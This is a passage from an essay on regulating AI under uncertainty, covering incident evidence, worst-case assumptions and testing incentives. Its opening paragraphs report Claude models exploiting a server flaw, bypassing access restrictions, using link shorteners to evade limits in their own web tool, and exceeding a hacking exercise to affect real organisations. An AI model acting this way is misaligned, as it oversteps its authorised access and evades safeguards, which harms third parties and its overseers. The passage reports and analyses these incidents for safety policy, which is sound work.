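Incidents show how models behave as well as what they can do. Anthropic's October account also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

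Claude Mythos 5 had caused more concern during a hacking exercise at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Because this happened in nine runs, planners cannot dismiss such behaviour as far-fetched. But the model was attempting a hacking task without its usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

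People have to look for incidents, and they can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic found a fourth case while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This wider search makes the count of four much more convincing than the original three.

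Waiting for incidents works better for harms that start small than for pandemics, where the first incident could kill millions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of a ChatGPT discussion forum in which posts about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream media reported the problem. Incidents can also lead to new tests, because evaluators can measure a failure such as altering records once they have seen an example. Anthropic describes its case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models".

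### Easier to add than to remove

A regulator could combine these methods by adding a harm to the worst-case assumption whenever there is a successful test, a clear trend, a sound causal argument or a serious incident. Removing the harm would require much stronger evidence, and the removal would expire, perhaps after six months or when someone published a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

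The rule would reflect how much stronger a success is as evidence than a failure. In the first section's example, one success is nearly conclusive, but each failure only multiplies the odds of a dangerous capability by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, so it takes six independent failures to lower the probability from 50% to below 1%.

Nuclear law has a rule of this kind. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* lets plants leave certain effects of a burst pipe out of the design basis only if analyses the NRC has reviewed and approved show that a rupture is extremely unlikely.

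One objection is that such a rule would never relax in practice. The worst case would include more and more harms, each with its own filters and drawbacks, and more people with harmless questions would be blocked. The problem would be worst in biology, where evaluators may never get strong enough evidence to remove a harm from the worst case. The rule would also give developers a reason to avoid testing, because a new test could easily add a harm but would rarely remove one.

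Nuclear regulators have relaxed other rules besides making the exception for pipes. Miller and colleagues report that the NRC removed some requirements it had introduced after Three Mile Island because they turned out to have no substantial safety benefit. But engineers understand how steel pipes fail far better than anyone understands what a language model cannot do, so AI regulators could rarely relax rules in the same way.

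Relaxing the precautions against a harm would work better than removing the harm from the worst-case assumptions. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, a developer might safely loosen its biology filters without claiming that its model had become less capable. As a dangerous capability came to look less likely, a developer could also drop the most expensive safeguards first and keep the cheap ones. A regulator could set an expiry date for harms that were added because of a trend or a theory, so that each is dropped unless someone makes the case for it again.

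The incentive to avoid testing is harder to remove. A regulator could require the tests, or assume that a model has any ability its developer chose not to test. Either policy would burden small developers, whose models may plainly lack the ability. Karnofsky's cheapest kind of test, a set of questions much easier than the dangerous task, could show that most of those models lack it.
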